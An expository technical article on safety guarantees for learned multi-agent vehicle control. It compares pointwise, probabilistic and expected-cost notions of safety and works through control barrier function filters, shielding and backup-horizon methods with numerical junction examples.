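# Safety guarantees during training and evaluation in learned multi-agent control

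## What a safety guarantee for learning agents says

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. An agent observes its situation, acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, to collect more reward later. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents do this at once in a shared environment. Researchers use it for groups of vehicles, drones and mobile robots because the resulting policies run fast and can coordinate without hand-written rules. The reward alone does not guarantee that agents avoid collisions. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) note in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that a penalty for colliding makes collisions rarer but does not rule them out, and that a policy behaves worse on road layouts that differ from those in training.

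Work at the border of machine learning and control theory tries to prove that, under listed assumptions, agents never enter an unsafe state, rarely enter one, or keep such entries low on average. These very different guarantees are all called "safe" in the literature. Some hold only after learning has finished, while others hold from the first episode.

### Vehicles at a junction

Suppose that $n$ vehicles learn to cross a junction without traffic lights. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, the state $x^i$ of vehicle $i$ consists of five numbers: two for position and one each for heading, speed and steering angle. The joint state $x$ stacks the states of all vehicles, so twelve vehicles give 60 numbers. Each vehicle controls its acceleration, between −6 and 3 m/s², and its steering rate. The joint control $u$ stacks the controls of all vehicles. A dynamics model $F$ computes the joint state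 0.1 seconds later from the current joint state and control, $x_{k+1}=F(x_k,u_k)$.

The safe set $S$ contains the joint states in which every vehicle keeps a small clearance from all other vehicles and from the edges of its lane. One can check the clearance from the lane edges for each vehicle separately. Checking for collisions requires the joint state, as Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, because whether two agents are too close depends on the states of both.

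The policy $\pi_\theta$, a neural network with weights $\theta$, maps vehicle $i$'s local observation $o^i_k$, rather than the joint state, to a target speed and a target steering angle. This output, before any safety correction, is the nominal action. In a common arrangement, centralized training with decentralized execution, the learning algorithm uses the joint state to train the policy, but afterwards the policy uses only each vehicle's own observation. A safety filter applied after the policy may need more information. For example, the decentralized filter of Xu and colleagues needs a broadcast of vehicle states and routes at every step.

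Training consists of many episodes, and the algorithm updates $\theta$ between them. During evaluation, $\theta$ stays fixed and the policy usually no longer randomizes its actions.

### Three claims that share a name

The strongest claim is pointwise safety: every constraint holds at every step of every trajectory. Garg and colleagues define a multi-agent system as safe if all trajectories that start in the safe set remain there. For vehicles this asks too much. A car that drives at 10 m/s toward a stationary car 5 m ahead is in $S$ at this instant, and with brakes that deliver 6 m/s² it needs 8.3 m to stop. *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) states the general point: a controller usually cannot keep the system inside all of $S$, so one identifies a subset $C\subseteq S$ that can be kept. The claim then reads

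$$x_0\in C \;\Rightarrow\; x_k\in C \ \text{ for all } k\ge 0,$$

and control theorists call a set with this property forward invariant.

A weaker claim bounds the probability of a violation during an episode of $T+1$ steps:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(x_k\in S \text{ for all } k=0,\dots,T\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

Here "for all" is inside the probability, so the guarantee covers all steps jointly, which is stronger than the same probability for each step separately. If a vehicle is safe with probability 0.999 at each step, and violations at different steps are independent, one minute of driving (600 steps) passes without a violation with probability 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55 percent. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) treats a chance constraint with probability 1 as identical to the hard constraint. The two are equivalent for most purposes, but a probability depends on a distribution of starts and disturbances,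 while a hard constraint can cover every disturbance in a given set, however unlikely.

The third claim concerns an average. Give each step a cost $c\ge 0$, for instance 1 if the joint state is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and limit the expected sum:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^k c(x_k,u_k)\Big]\ \le\ \xi .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and values below 1 give later steps less weight. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) write in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this formulation is among the most popular in the field because the constraint has the same structure as the reward and the same algorithms can handle both. They also note that it captures only "averaged" safety. In an invented example, three policies each drive 1,000 episodes, with $\gamma$ set to 1 and a limit $\xi$ of 0.5 unsafe steps per episode.

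| Policy | Episodes with a crash | Unsafe steps per crash | Average cost per episode | Meets the limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 0.5 | yes |
| B | 500 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| C | 10 | 100 | 1.0 | no |

An algorithm's report that a policy satisfies the constraint does not show how often that policy crashes. Policy B satisfies the constraint but crashes in half of all episodes, while Policy C violates it but crashes in one episode out of a hundred.

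A sufficiently strict limit on expected cost also limits the probability of a violation. The expected number of unsafe steps is never smaller than the probability of at least one, so a limit of $\xi=0.01$ with $\gamma=1$ means that at most 1 percent of episodes contain a violation. Wachi and colleagues therefore call the cost constraint a conservative approximation of the chance constraint. It rules out some policies that would meet the probability limit, such as one that crashes in 1 of every 200 episodes but stays unsafe for ten steps each time.

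Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with their choice of cost, discounting raises the bound on the violation probability from $\delta$ to $\kappa\delta$, where $\kappa$ is the average of $\gamma^{-k}$ over the episode. With $\gamma=0.99$, a nominal bound of 1 percent becomes 1.7 percent over 100 steps and about 30 percent over 500. Tightening the threshold by the factor $\kappa$ restores the original bound but makes the policy more cautious.

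### Why training is the harder case

A policy that learns must try actions whose outcome it cannot yet predict. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute unsafe actions during training to this exploration, in which the agent gives up immediate reward to find actions that may earn more later, and some of the actions it tries are dangerous. At the end of training, the best of the unfiltered policies that Xu and colleagues trained still collided 0.38 to 0.64 times per kilometer, depending on the map. With the random variation in their actions switched off, they collided 0.05 times per kilometer on the same maps.

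The risk grows with the number of learners. If each of twelve vehicles independently tries a risky action in 1 percent of steps, at least one vehicle does so in about 11 percent of steps. Since the policy changes with every update, checking the network after update 100 does not guarantee that it is safe after update 101. Learning under such conditions is usually called safe exploration, and *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the term to mean that constraints hold with probability one, even during training.

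The stricter requirement, safety during training, matters when vehicles learn or fine-tune on real roads. A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, and learning from recorded data involves no driving. There are three ways to meet this requirement, each with a different basis.

A fixed filter between the policy and the vehicles can make the system provably safe whatever the policy proposes. The theorem covers every policy, so it holds during exploration and after bad updates. In the training loop of Xu and colleagues, the environment executes the filtered control while the learning algorithm records the action that the policy sampled, so the learner treats the filter as part of the environment. The proof depends on a dynamics model, the set $C$, and a rule that finds a safe action at every state in $C$, all of which must be in place before the first episode.

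A second option is a filter that improves with data. Guerrier and colleagues describe filters that estimate the unknown part of the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction an error band. This method needs an initial region that is known to be safe, where the vehicles can collect their first data. It also needs an assumption about how irregular the unknown part can be, because without one no finite amount of data bounds the error. The error band must hold for all states and all updates at once, and each updated filter must have a safe action available for the vehicles' current state. The resulting guarantee is normally probabilistic.

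The guarantee can also rest on the learning algorithm, without any filter and without a dynamics model. Mestres and colleagues constrain the policy update. Let $V_1(\theta)$ be the amount by which the policy with weights $\theta$ exceeds its limit, for example its crash probability minus $\delta$. Their algorithm looks for the change of weights $\Delta$ that is closest to the ordinary learning step and satisfies

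$$\alpha V_1(\theta)+\nabla V_1(\theta)^\top \Delta+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\Delta\|^2\le 0 ,$$

with positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. While the policy is well within its limit, the constraint leaves room to move; near the limit it allows only changes that do not increase $V_1$. If the initial policy is safe, then over $K$ updates, with probability at least $1-K\bar\delta$, the excess never rises above a margin that depends on the bias and the sampling error of the estimates. Two probabilities are at work here. The limit $\delta$ governs how often a policy may crash, and $\bar\delta$ how often an update may go wrong because its data were unrepresentative.

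The proof assumes a smooth constraint function, small enough steps, a solvable update problem at every iteration, estimates with bounded bias, and enough episodes per update. Mestres and colleagues give two lower bounds on the number of episodes. For a sampling error of 0.01 in a quantity between −1 and 1, and $\bar\delta=0.001$, the first is about 166,000 episodes per update. The second grows with the number of network weights. They acknowledge that their experiments, on a humanoid robot and a small drone, did not meet the conditions on episodes and step size. Even if every condition held, the theorem would still allow crashes at a rate of about $\delta$, which is about a hundred crashes over 10,000 training episodes with $\delta=0.01$.

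### The barrier condition and the filter built on it

Most pointwise guarantees for continuous motion use a control barrier function (CBF). One chooses a function $h$ of the state that is nonnegative exactly on the set $C$ to be kept, so that $h$ measures a safety margin, and limits how fast the margin may shrink. For a system $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, in which the control enters linearly, the condition is

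$$\dot h(x,u)=\nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is a continuous, strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. With a large margin the right-hand side is very negative and almost any control passes. As the margin goes to zero the permitted rate of decrease goes to zero too, so $h$ cannot cross into negative values. A controller that acts at discrete steps uses

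$$h(x_{k+1})\ \ge\ (1-\lambda)\,h(x_k),\qquad 0<\lambda\le 1 .$$

With $\lambda=0.2$, a margin of 10 m may fall to 8 m in one step and to 6.4 m in the next. With $\lambda=1$, the next margin only has to be nonnegative.

A function $h$ gives a guarantee only if it is a valid barrier function, meaning that every state in its set has an admissible action that satisfies the condition. The gap to a stationary car is only a candidate barrier function, because in some states of its set no admissible action satisfies the condition now and leaves one that satisfies it later. For example, at 10 m/s a vehicle covers 1 m per step of 0.1 seconds, and with $\lambda=0.2$ this satisfies the condition until the gap has shrunk to 5 m. By then no braking within the limits can prevent a collision.

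For this simple case one can construct a valid function by subtracting the braking distance from the gap. With gap $d$, speed $v$ and maximum braking $b$,

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2b},\qquad \dot h=-v-\frac{v}{b}\,u ,$$

and with $\alpha(h)=\alpha h$ the condition becomes $u\le b\,(\alpha h/v-1)$ for a moving vehicle. Full braking, $u=-b$, always satisfies it while $h\ge 0$. Let $b=6$ m/s², $v=10$ m/s and $\alpha=1$ per second. At a gap of 30 m the bound is +7 m/s², more than the engine can deliver, so the policy may do as it likes. At 15 m the bound is −2 m/s².

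A safety filter uses the condition to correct the policy as little as possible. At each step it solves

$$u^*=\arg\min_{u\in U}\ \|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ge-\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $U$ contains the controls that the vehicle can physically apply. If the policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s² at a gap of 15 m, the filter returns −2. The objective is quadratic and the constraint linear in $u$, which makes this a quadratic program, a kind of problem that standard software solves in real time. If $h$ is a valid barrier function, the filtered system never leaves $C$, as *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) summarizes the standard result; the proof belongs to the next section. In discrete time the constraint involves $h(F(x,u))$, in general no longer linear in $u$, and one obtains a quadratic program only by approximation.

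The joint program for the twelve vehicles at the junction has 90 constraints, one for each of the 66 pairs of vehicles and two per vehicle for the edges of its lane. The joint control must satisfy all of them at once.

### Three ways to correct an action

The quadratic program moves an action to the nearest safe one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls this action projection and distinguishes it from action replacement and action masking. All three use a verification function $\varphi(x,u)$ that equals 1 if the action $u$ is verified safe in state $x$ and 0 otherwise. The function may reject some safe actions, but it never approves an unsafe one.

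Replacement leaves a verified action alone and exchanges any other for a substitute, either a random draw from the verified actions or a fixed failsafe maneuver such as braking to a stop. This requires only one safe action per state, but the correction can be abrupt, since a slightly unsafe proposal may trigger full braking. Projection returns the solution of

$$\arg\min_{\hat u}\ \operatorname{dist}(u,\hat u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \varphi(x,\hat u)=1 ,$$

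and thus needs a notion of distance between actions and an optimization problem that always has a solution. Masking intervenes earlier. The policy can choose only among verified actions, and for a finite list of actions the probabilities of the remaining ones are rescaled to sum to one:

$$\pi_m(u\,|\,x)=\frac{\varphi(x,u)\,\pi(u\,|\,x)}{\sum_{u'}\varphi(x,u')\,\pi(u'\,|\,x)} .$$

This requires giving the filter a large part of the safe action set in advance, which is easy for actions such as "go, wait, brake" and hard for continuous steering. Researchers usually call the filter a shield when the verification uses a finite model and a logical specification.

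The choice also affects what the policy learns. Projection sends every rejected action to the boundary of the safe set, so the vehicles explore that boundary far more than the interior. Replacing rejected actions with a failsafe maneuver produces a lot of braking. The designer must also decide whether to credit the reward to the proposed action or the executed one. In tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues found that adding a penalty for each intervention improved training. Xu and colleagues also add a penalty, because otherwise a policy that relies on its filter keeps proposing unsafe actions.

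### Premises that the proofs share

Garg and colleagues rate methods on whether suitable assumptions lead to a safe policy and whether those assumptions hold in practice. In their rating, shielding, which they take to include barrier filters, meets both criteria, while learned barrier functions and constrained MARL meet only the first. These ratings cover whole families of methods, so assessing a single theorem still requires going through its premises, and at the junction there are seven to look for.

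- Safe start. The first joint state must lie in $C$; membership in $S$ is too little. Every new training episode is a new start, and so is every vehicle that enters the scene later.
- Model accuracy. Krasowski and colleagues require a conformant model, one whose predictions include everything that the real system can do. If a wet road halves the braking in the example above, the car at 10 m/s needs 16.7 m to stop, and a gap of 15 m that the filter rates as comfortable already means a collision. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows what can survive a disturbance: under suitable conditions, a relaxed, larger set stays invariant in place of the original one.
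- A valid barrier function. Xu and colleagues observe that no general method produces one under control limits, and that candidates often take its place in practice.
- A feasible filter. Constraints that are each satisfiable can conflict, as when one vehicle must brake for the car ahead and clear the path of a car from the side. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that the quadratic program may then have no solution. The proof does not cover whatever the software does next, unless that fallback has a proof of its own. Recursive feasibility excludes the case: a filter that can find a safe action now can find one at every later step.
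- Timing. The guarantee of Xu and colleagues refers to the sampling instants. At 50 km/h a vehicle travels 1.4 m between two of them, and any delay in computing or braking adds to that distance.
- Behavior of the other agents. A proof may assume that every vehicle runs the same filter, that the others stay within known limits, or nothing at all. Since the last is rarely achievable, many authors settle for what Krasowski and colleagues describe as legal or passive safety, which does not count unavoidable collisions that others cause. A vehicle can satisfy such a theorem and still end up in a crash.
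- Sensing and communication. The policy may work from a partial observation, but the filter must evaluate $h$, and for that it needs the relevant states, its own and its neighbors'. Krasowski and colleagues assume a fully observable state with bounded precision. Xu and colleagues assume reliable broadcasts without delay.

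## Proofs that assume an exact model

Suppose that the dynamics model $F$ predicts the next joint state without error, and that a single filter with access to the joint state chooses the controls of all vehicles. Then the proof that the vehicles never leave $C$ takes only a few lines. Finding a function $h$ that meets the premises when brakes and engines have limits is harder.

### Induction over time steps

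Let $C$ be the set of joint states with $h(x)\ge 0$. At step 0 the margin $h(x_0)$ is nonnegative because the vehicles start in $C$. Now suppose that $h(x_k)\ge 0$ at some step $k$. Since $h$ is a valid barrier function, some admissible control $u_k$ satisfies the barrier condition. The filter finds such a control and the vehicles apply it. Since the model is exact, they arrive at $F(x_k,u_k)$, so

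$$h(x_{k+1})=h(F(x_k,u_k))\ \ge\ (1-\lambda)\,h(x_k)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

The last inequality uses $\lambda\le 1$. The new state is again in $C$, so repeating the argument gives $h(x_k)\ge(1-\lambda)^k h(x_0)$ for every $k$.

The proof thus assumes a safe start, a valid function, a filter that delivers a suitable control at every step, and an exact model. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) lists the first three as hypotheses of its invariance proposition. The exact model is easy to overlook because it is part of the system equation. *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) adds a result for vehicles that start outside $C$. If they can satisfy the condition there too, the same inequalities show that the lower bound on $h$ rises toward zero. The bound converges to zero but does not guarantee a return to $C$ by a fixed time. With $\lambda=0.5$,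 for example, a violation of 1 m may still be about 1 mm after ten steps.

The proof uses a comparison because continuous time has no next step. Let $y$ solve $\dot y=-\alpha(y)$ with $y(0)=h(x(0))\ge 0$. Because $\alpha(0)=0$, $y$ stays nonnegative. The margin $h$ starts at the same value and falls no faster, so $h(x(t))\ge y(t)\ge 0$. With $\alpha(h)=\alpha h$, the lower bound is $e^{-\alpha t}h(x(0))$.

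The control must satisfy the inequality at every instant and be Lipschitz continuous in the state, meaning that its rate of change with the state is bounded, so that the equations of motion have exactly one solution. If the inequality holds only on $C$ and not in a neighborhood of it, the comparison fails for a trajectory that has just left $C$, and the proof needs an argument at the boundary instead. The version of the theorem that Garg and colleagues reproduce therefore requires $\nabla h\ne 0$ on the boundary, because where the gradient vanishes, the condition becomes $0\ge 0$ and permits any control. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) notes that Nagumo's theorem, the classical tool for the boundary argument, also assumes that solutions exist for all time, and uses a theorem by Brezis to avoid this assumption.

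The continuous and discrete conditions describe the same decay. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) derives the discrete condition by evaluating the continuous lower bound after one sampling period $\Delta t$. For a linear $\alpha$, this gives $1-\lambda=e^{-\alpha\Delta t}$. With $\Delta t=0.1$ seconds, $\alpha=1$ per second corresponds to $\lambda\approx 0.095$, and $\alpha\approx 6.9$ per second corresponds to $\lambda=0.5$.

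### Constraints that the action affects late

The continuous condition restricts the control only if the control appears in $\dot h$. For a car at distance $d$ behind a stopped car, $\dot d=-v$ does not contain the acceleration $u$, which changes the distance only by changing the speed $v$. The relative degree is the number of differentiations needed before the control appears, which is 2 here.

High-order barrier functions, which Xiao and Belta introduced in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019), handle this case with a chain of functions. Each function combines the previous one with its derivative, and the chain ends when the control appears. For the car, with linear functions and positive constants $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, it reads

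$$\psi_0=d,\qquad \psi_1=\dot\psi_0+\alpha_1\psi_0=\alpha_1 d-v,$$

$$\psi_2=\dot\psi_1+\alpha_2\psi_1=-u-\alpha_1 v+\alpha_2(\alpha_1 d-v)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

The filter enforces only the last inequality. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (2026) notes that this inequality remains linear in the control (up to a constant), so the filter problem can remain a quadratic program.

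The proof works backward from $\psi_2$ to $d$. Since $\psi_2\ge 0$ means $\dot\psi_1\ge-\alpha_2\psi_1$, the comparison argument shows that $\psi_1$ stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative. Then $\psi_1\ge 0$ means $\dot d\ge-\alpha_1 d$, so $d$ also stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative. Because both initial conditions are needed, *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) stresses that the construction guarantees safety only for starts in the intersection of $\{\psi_0\ge 0\}$ and $\{\psi_1\ge 0\}$. With $\alpha_1=2$ per second, a car at 10 m/s must start at least 5 m away for the theorem to apply.

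The last inequality can also require more braking than a car can produce. Where $v=\alpha_1 d$, it requires a deceleration of at least $\alpha_1 v$, which is 20 m/s² for $\alpha_1=2$ and $v=10$ m/s. A car that can brake at 6 m/s² needs $\alpha_1\le 0.6$ per second to satisfy the inequality at all speeds up to 10 m/s. It must then keep a gap of at least 16.7 m at 10 m/s, which is twice its stopping distance.

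The check takes one line for this car, but in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024) call it difficult in general. They also describe the performance of high-order methods as highly sensitive to the coefficients. Some designers add a speed restriction by hand. *Collision-Aware Density-Driven Control of Multi-Agent Systems via Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a second barrier function to lower the permitted approach speed near an obstacle, because acceleration limits may otherwise keep an agent from stopping in time.

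### A car that brakes too late

A similar delay appears in discrete time. Xu and colleagues simulate their vehicles with the explicit Euler method, which moves each vehicle for 0.1 seconds at its old speed and only then updates the speed. A control chosen at step $k$ therefore first affects the position at step $k+2$. The standard barrier condition, applied to the first gap that the control can influence, is

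$$d_{k+2}\ \ge\ (1-\lambda)\,d_{k+1}\qquad\Longleftrightarrow\qquad v_{k+1}\,\Delta t\ \le\ \lambda\, d_{k+1} .$$

In words, the distance covered in one step must not exceed the fraction $\lambda$ of the remaining gap.

Suppose a car approaches a stopped car at 10 m/s, with braking limited to 6 m/s² and $\lambda=0.5$. It covers 1 m per step, so the condition does not require braking until the gap is about 2 m, although stopping takes about 8.3 m. If the next gap will be 1.9 m, the condition permits a speed of 9.5 m/s, and the filter brakes at 5 m/s² to reach it. One step later, the condition permits only 4.75 m/s. Slowing to that speed in one step would take a deceleration of 47.5 m/s², so the filter problem has no solution. Even with full braking from then on, the car hits the stopped car at more than 8 m/s.

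At every earlier step, the filter found a control that satisfied its condition. The induction fails because the gap $d$ is only a candidate barrier function. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the filter intervene earlier. The table assumes the car holds 10 m/s until the condition becomes binding.

| $\lambda$ | Gap at which the condition becomes binding | Deceleration required one step later | Can full braking still prevent a collision? |
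|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 m | 50 m/s² | no |
| 0.1 | 10 m | 10 m/s² | yes |
| 0.06 | 16.7 m | 6 m/s² | yes |

The filter problem again becomes infeasible with $\lambda=0.1$. An emergency brake could still stop the car in time, but the barrier theorem does not cover it. With $\lambda=0.06$, the condition remains satisfiable at speeds up to 10 m/s.

That choice forces cars to keep unnecessarily large gaps at low speed, because the condition permits a speed proportional to the gap, while the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. $\lambda$ has to fall to about 0.043 to cover speeds up to the 50 km/h limit in the simulation of Xu and colleagues. A car approaching a queue at 2 m/s then has to stay 4.6 m away, although it could stop within 0.33 m.

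Infeasibility is common in dense traffic. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, filters with one-step conditions had to relax their constraints in 18 to 59 percent of steps.

### The smallest margin until standstill

For one car behind an obstacle, the gap minus the braking distance is a valid control barrier function. No such formula exists for twelve rectangular vehicles on curved lanes, so Xu and colleagues base their backup-horizon control barrier function (BH-CBF) on a simulation of the braking.

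The proof relies on a backup policy $\pi_b$, under which every vehicle brakes as hard as it can until it stops, while steering along the centerline of its route. It uses three properties of this policy: the controls are always within the limits, each vehicle's maneuver depends only on its own current state and route, and every vehicle stops after finitely many steps and stays stopped.

Each safety constraint $e$, such as the clearance between two particular vehicles, has a margin $h_e$ that is nonnegative when the constraint holds. Let $\varphi_t(x)$ be the joint state after $t$ steps of the backup policy from $x$. The backup value is the smallest margin along this simulated braking maneuver:

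$$B_e(x)=\min_{1\le t\le N} h_e(\varphi_t(x)) .$$

The horizon $N$ must be long enough for every vehicle to stop, even if its first control accelerates it. Xu and colleagues prove that $N\ge \lceil v/(b\,\Delta t)\rceil+2$ suffices, where $v$ and $b$ are the speed and braking deceleration of the vehicle that takes longest to stop. At 10 m/s and 6 m/s², this gives 19 steps. All vehicles remain stopped after the horizon, so the minimum over the horizon is also the minimum over the entire future.

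The certified set contains the states that are safe now and stay safe under the backup policy,

$$C=\{x\in S:\ B_e(x)\ge 0\ \text{ for every constraint } e\},$$

and the filter looks for the admissible control closest to the nominal one that satisfies

$$B_e(F(x_k,u))\ \ge\ (1-\lambda)\,B_e(x_k)\quad\text{for every } e .$$

This is the ordinary barrier condition with $B_e$ in place of the raw margin. To evaluate it, the filter simulates one step with the candidate control and then the backup maneuver. The filter chooses only the present control, so it does not have to optimize a sequence of future controls.

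For the car at 10 m/s, the simulated stopping distance is 8.84 m, slightly more than the 8.3 m of continuous braking, because each Euler step uses the old speed. Ignoring the small required clearance, the backup value is the gap minus 8.84 m. Holding the speed reduces the backup value by 1 m per step, and $\lambda=0.5$ allows it to fall by at most half its current value. The condition therefore becomes binding at a backup value of 2 m, which is a gap of 10.84 m, while the one-step condition with the same $\lambda$ becomes binding at a gap of 2 m. At a gap of 10 m, the filter requires braking at about 2.5 m/s². Full braking always satisfies the condition because it leaves the backup value unchanged.

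### The centralized theorem and its fallback

Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues extends this observation to all vehicles and all constraints. Its first part shows that in every state of $C$, the joint backup control solves the filter problem. Vehicles that apply this control follow the braking maneuver that the filter has already simulated. Every margin along that maneuver is at least $B_e(x_k)$, which is at least $(1-\lambda)B_e(x_k)$ because $B_e(x_k)\ge 0$. Since one control satisfies all the constraints, they cannot conflict, and this holds for all 90 constraints on the twelve vehicles at the junction.

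The second part of the proof is by induction. Suppose that $x_k\in C$ and that the vehicles apply any control that solves the filter problem. The barrier condition gives $B_e(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\lambda)B_e(x_k)\ge 0$, so the vehicles can still brake safely from the next state. This does not show that the next state is itself safe, because the minimum in $B_e(x_{k+1})$ starts one step later. But because of the delay in the model, the next positions do not depend on the current control, so they coincide with the first positions of the braking maneuver simulated from $x_k$, whose margins are nonnegative. Hence $x_{k+1}\in C$, and by the first part the next filter problem has a solution, which proves recursive feasibility.

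The proof relies on an exact model when it treats the simulated positions as the positions the vehicles reach. In the simulations, new vehicles appear only at points that keep the joint state in $C$. The theorem does not guarantee progress, because every constraint holds even if all vehicles stand still in the middle of the junction forever. $C$ also excludes some states from which a collision is avoidable, such as those where two vehicles could avoid each other only by swerving, because the backup policy brakes along the route.

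The theorem requires a control that solves the filter problem exactly, but the problem is nonconvex, so a solver may miss a solution or return a control that violates a constraint. Xu and colleagues therefore compute a candidate control using a quadratic program with linearized constraints, softened by penalized slack variables, and then check it exactly against the original inequalities, without slack. If the candidate fails, the filter adds the violated inequalities, linearized at the candidate, and solves again, at most three times. If the candidate still fails, the filter switches the vehicles involved in violated constraints to their backup controls and repeats the check.

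Their Proposition 1 guarantees that this procedure ends with a valid control. Switching one vehicle to the backup can break a constraint that held before, for instance when a second vehicle's control was safe only if the first cleared the way. But every pass switches at least one more vehicle, so there are at most as many passes as vehicles. Each constraint involves at most two vehicles, and by Theorem 1 it holds once those vehicles use the backup. A poor optimizer therefore makes driving less comfortable and adds time, but it does not make driving unsafe. An emergency stop after a failed one-step filter lacks this guarantee, because nothing ensures that the stop begins early enough.

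The check tolerates an error of $\tau=0.4$ mm per inequality, and the condition limits how much these errors can add up over many steps. Because $B_e(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\lambda)B_e(x_k)-\tau$, the backup value never falls below $-\tau/\lambda$, or $-4$ mm for $\lambda=0.1$. The required clearances of 2 cm to the lane edges and 10 cm between vehicles are large enough to cover this shortfall.

### Other filters that keep a way out

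Model predictive shielding uses the same simulated maneuver but a simpler correction. It applies the nominal action if the backup policy would still be safe one step later, and otherwise applies the backup action. Xu and colleagues point out that with the same model and backup policy, this test is their condition with $\lambda=1$. The invariance proof also applies, because the backup action passes the test in every certified state.

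The two filters brake the car differently. At a gap of 10 m and a speed of 10 m/s, model predictive shielding lets the policy hold its speed, because 0.16 m of backup value remains after the step. One step later the test fails and the car brakes at the full 6 m/s². By then, the BH-CBF filter with $\lambda=0.5$ has already begun braking at 2.5 m/s². *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes the same contrast. Backup barrier functions return the closest admissible input, while model predictive shielding and gatekeeper choose between the nominal and the backup policy. In the multi-agent version that Garg and colleagues review, the shield can switch agents individually, so one risky action does not force the whole group to brake, but a central computer still has to run the shield.

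Older backup barrier functions simulate the backup policy over a fixed horizon $T$ and require it to end in a terminal set $C_0$, from which the backup policy is known to stay safe forever. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) restates the theorem behind this: for every $T>0$, the states from which the backup policy reaches $C_0$ after time $T$ without leaving $S$ form a set that contains $C_0$ and in which some control can always keep the system. A longer horizon enlarges this set. If $C_0$ consists of safe standstill states and $T$ is one second, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in time only if it is going slower than 6 m/s. A car at 10 m/s is then outside the set even on an empty road. The BH-CBF avoids this because its horizon grows with speed.

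The fixed-horizon method has further complications in continuous time. According to *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, the smallest margin may not be differentiable because it is a minimum of several functions, and even where it is differentiable, the barrier condition can be nonconvex in the control. A computer can also check the simulated trajectory at only finitely many points. *SafeSpace* (2026) notes that this relaxes the safe set, so the check may accept a state whose trajectory is unsafe between checked points.

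At each step, predictive safety filters search for a sequence of controls that ends in a set known to be safe, rather than using a maneuver fixed in advance. This terminal constraint gives them recursive feasibility. Garg and colleagues describe a multi-agent filter that omits the constraint so that it can solve a quadratic program. Its developers reported no infeasible steps in hardware tests, but omitting the constraint removes the proof that such steps cannot occur.

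Hamilton–Jacobi reachability goes furthest and considers every possible control strategy. With an exact model and no disturbances, it computes

$$V(x)=\max_{\text{control strategies}}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ h(x_t),$$

where $h$ is the smallest of all the margins. The states with $V(x)\ge 0$ are those from which some strategy keeps the vehicles safe forever. Since the maximum includes the backup policy, this set contains every certified set that a fixed backup can produce, and Xu and colleagues accordingly call the resulting filter the least restrictive. Its cost, however, grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten grid points per variable, one vehicle with five variables needs 100,000 grid points, two vehicles need 10 billion, and twelve need $10^{60}$. Researchers therefore solve the problem for pairs of agents, but Garg and colleagues caution that the pairwise guarantees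 do not hold for the full group. An action that avoids one neighbor may lead toward another.

### Between the sampling instants

Theorem 1 holds only at the sampling instants, which are 0.1 seconds apart. In that time, two vehicles closing at 20 m/s get 2 m nearer to each other, which is twenty times the required clearance of 10 cm.

A collision can fall between two sampling instants. Suppose two vehicles, each 4.6 m long and 2 m wide, cross at right angles at a constant 10 m/s. At one instant, the front of the eastbound vehicle is 10 cm from the side of the northbound one, whose tail needs another 0.9 m to clear the eastbound vehicle's path. One step later, the tail is 10 cm clear of that path, and the eastbound vehicle has moved 0.9 m into the space the other has just left. The clearance is 10 cm at both instants, but between them the vehicles overlap for 0.08 seconds, by up to 40 cm. If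 the lane margins hold, the first state belongs to the certified set, because braking from it is safe at every later sampling instant. Theorem 1 still holds, although the vehicles have collided. A simulation that checks for overlap only at the sampling instants would not count this collision.

Work on sampled-data systems, in which a computer updates the control at fixed times while the vehicle moves continuously, closes the gap with additional margins. Tan and colleagues require the predicted margin at the end of each interval to satisfy

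$$h(x_{k+1})-h(x_k)\ \ge\ -\gamma(h(x_k))+\delta ,$$

where $\gamma$ is a strictly increasing function with $\gamma(0)=0$ and $|\gamma(s)|\le|s|$. If $h(x_k)\ge 0$, the next margin is then at least $\delta$. Within the interval, $h$ can differ from this value by at most the product of the largest gradient of $h$, the largest speed of the state and the length of the interval. If $\delta$ is at least as large as this product, $h$ never becomes negative. For two vehicles closing at up to 20 m/s, with $h$ as their distance, this gives $\delta=2$ m.

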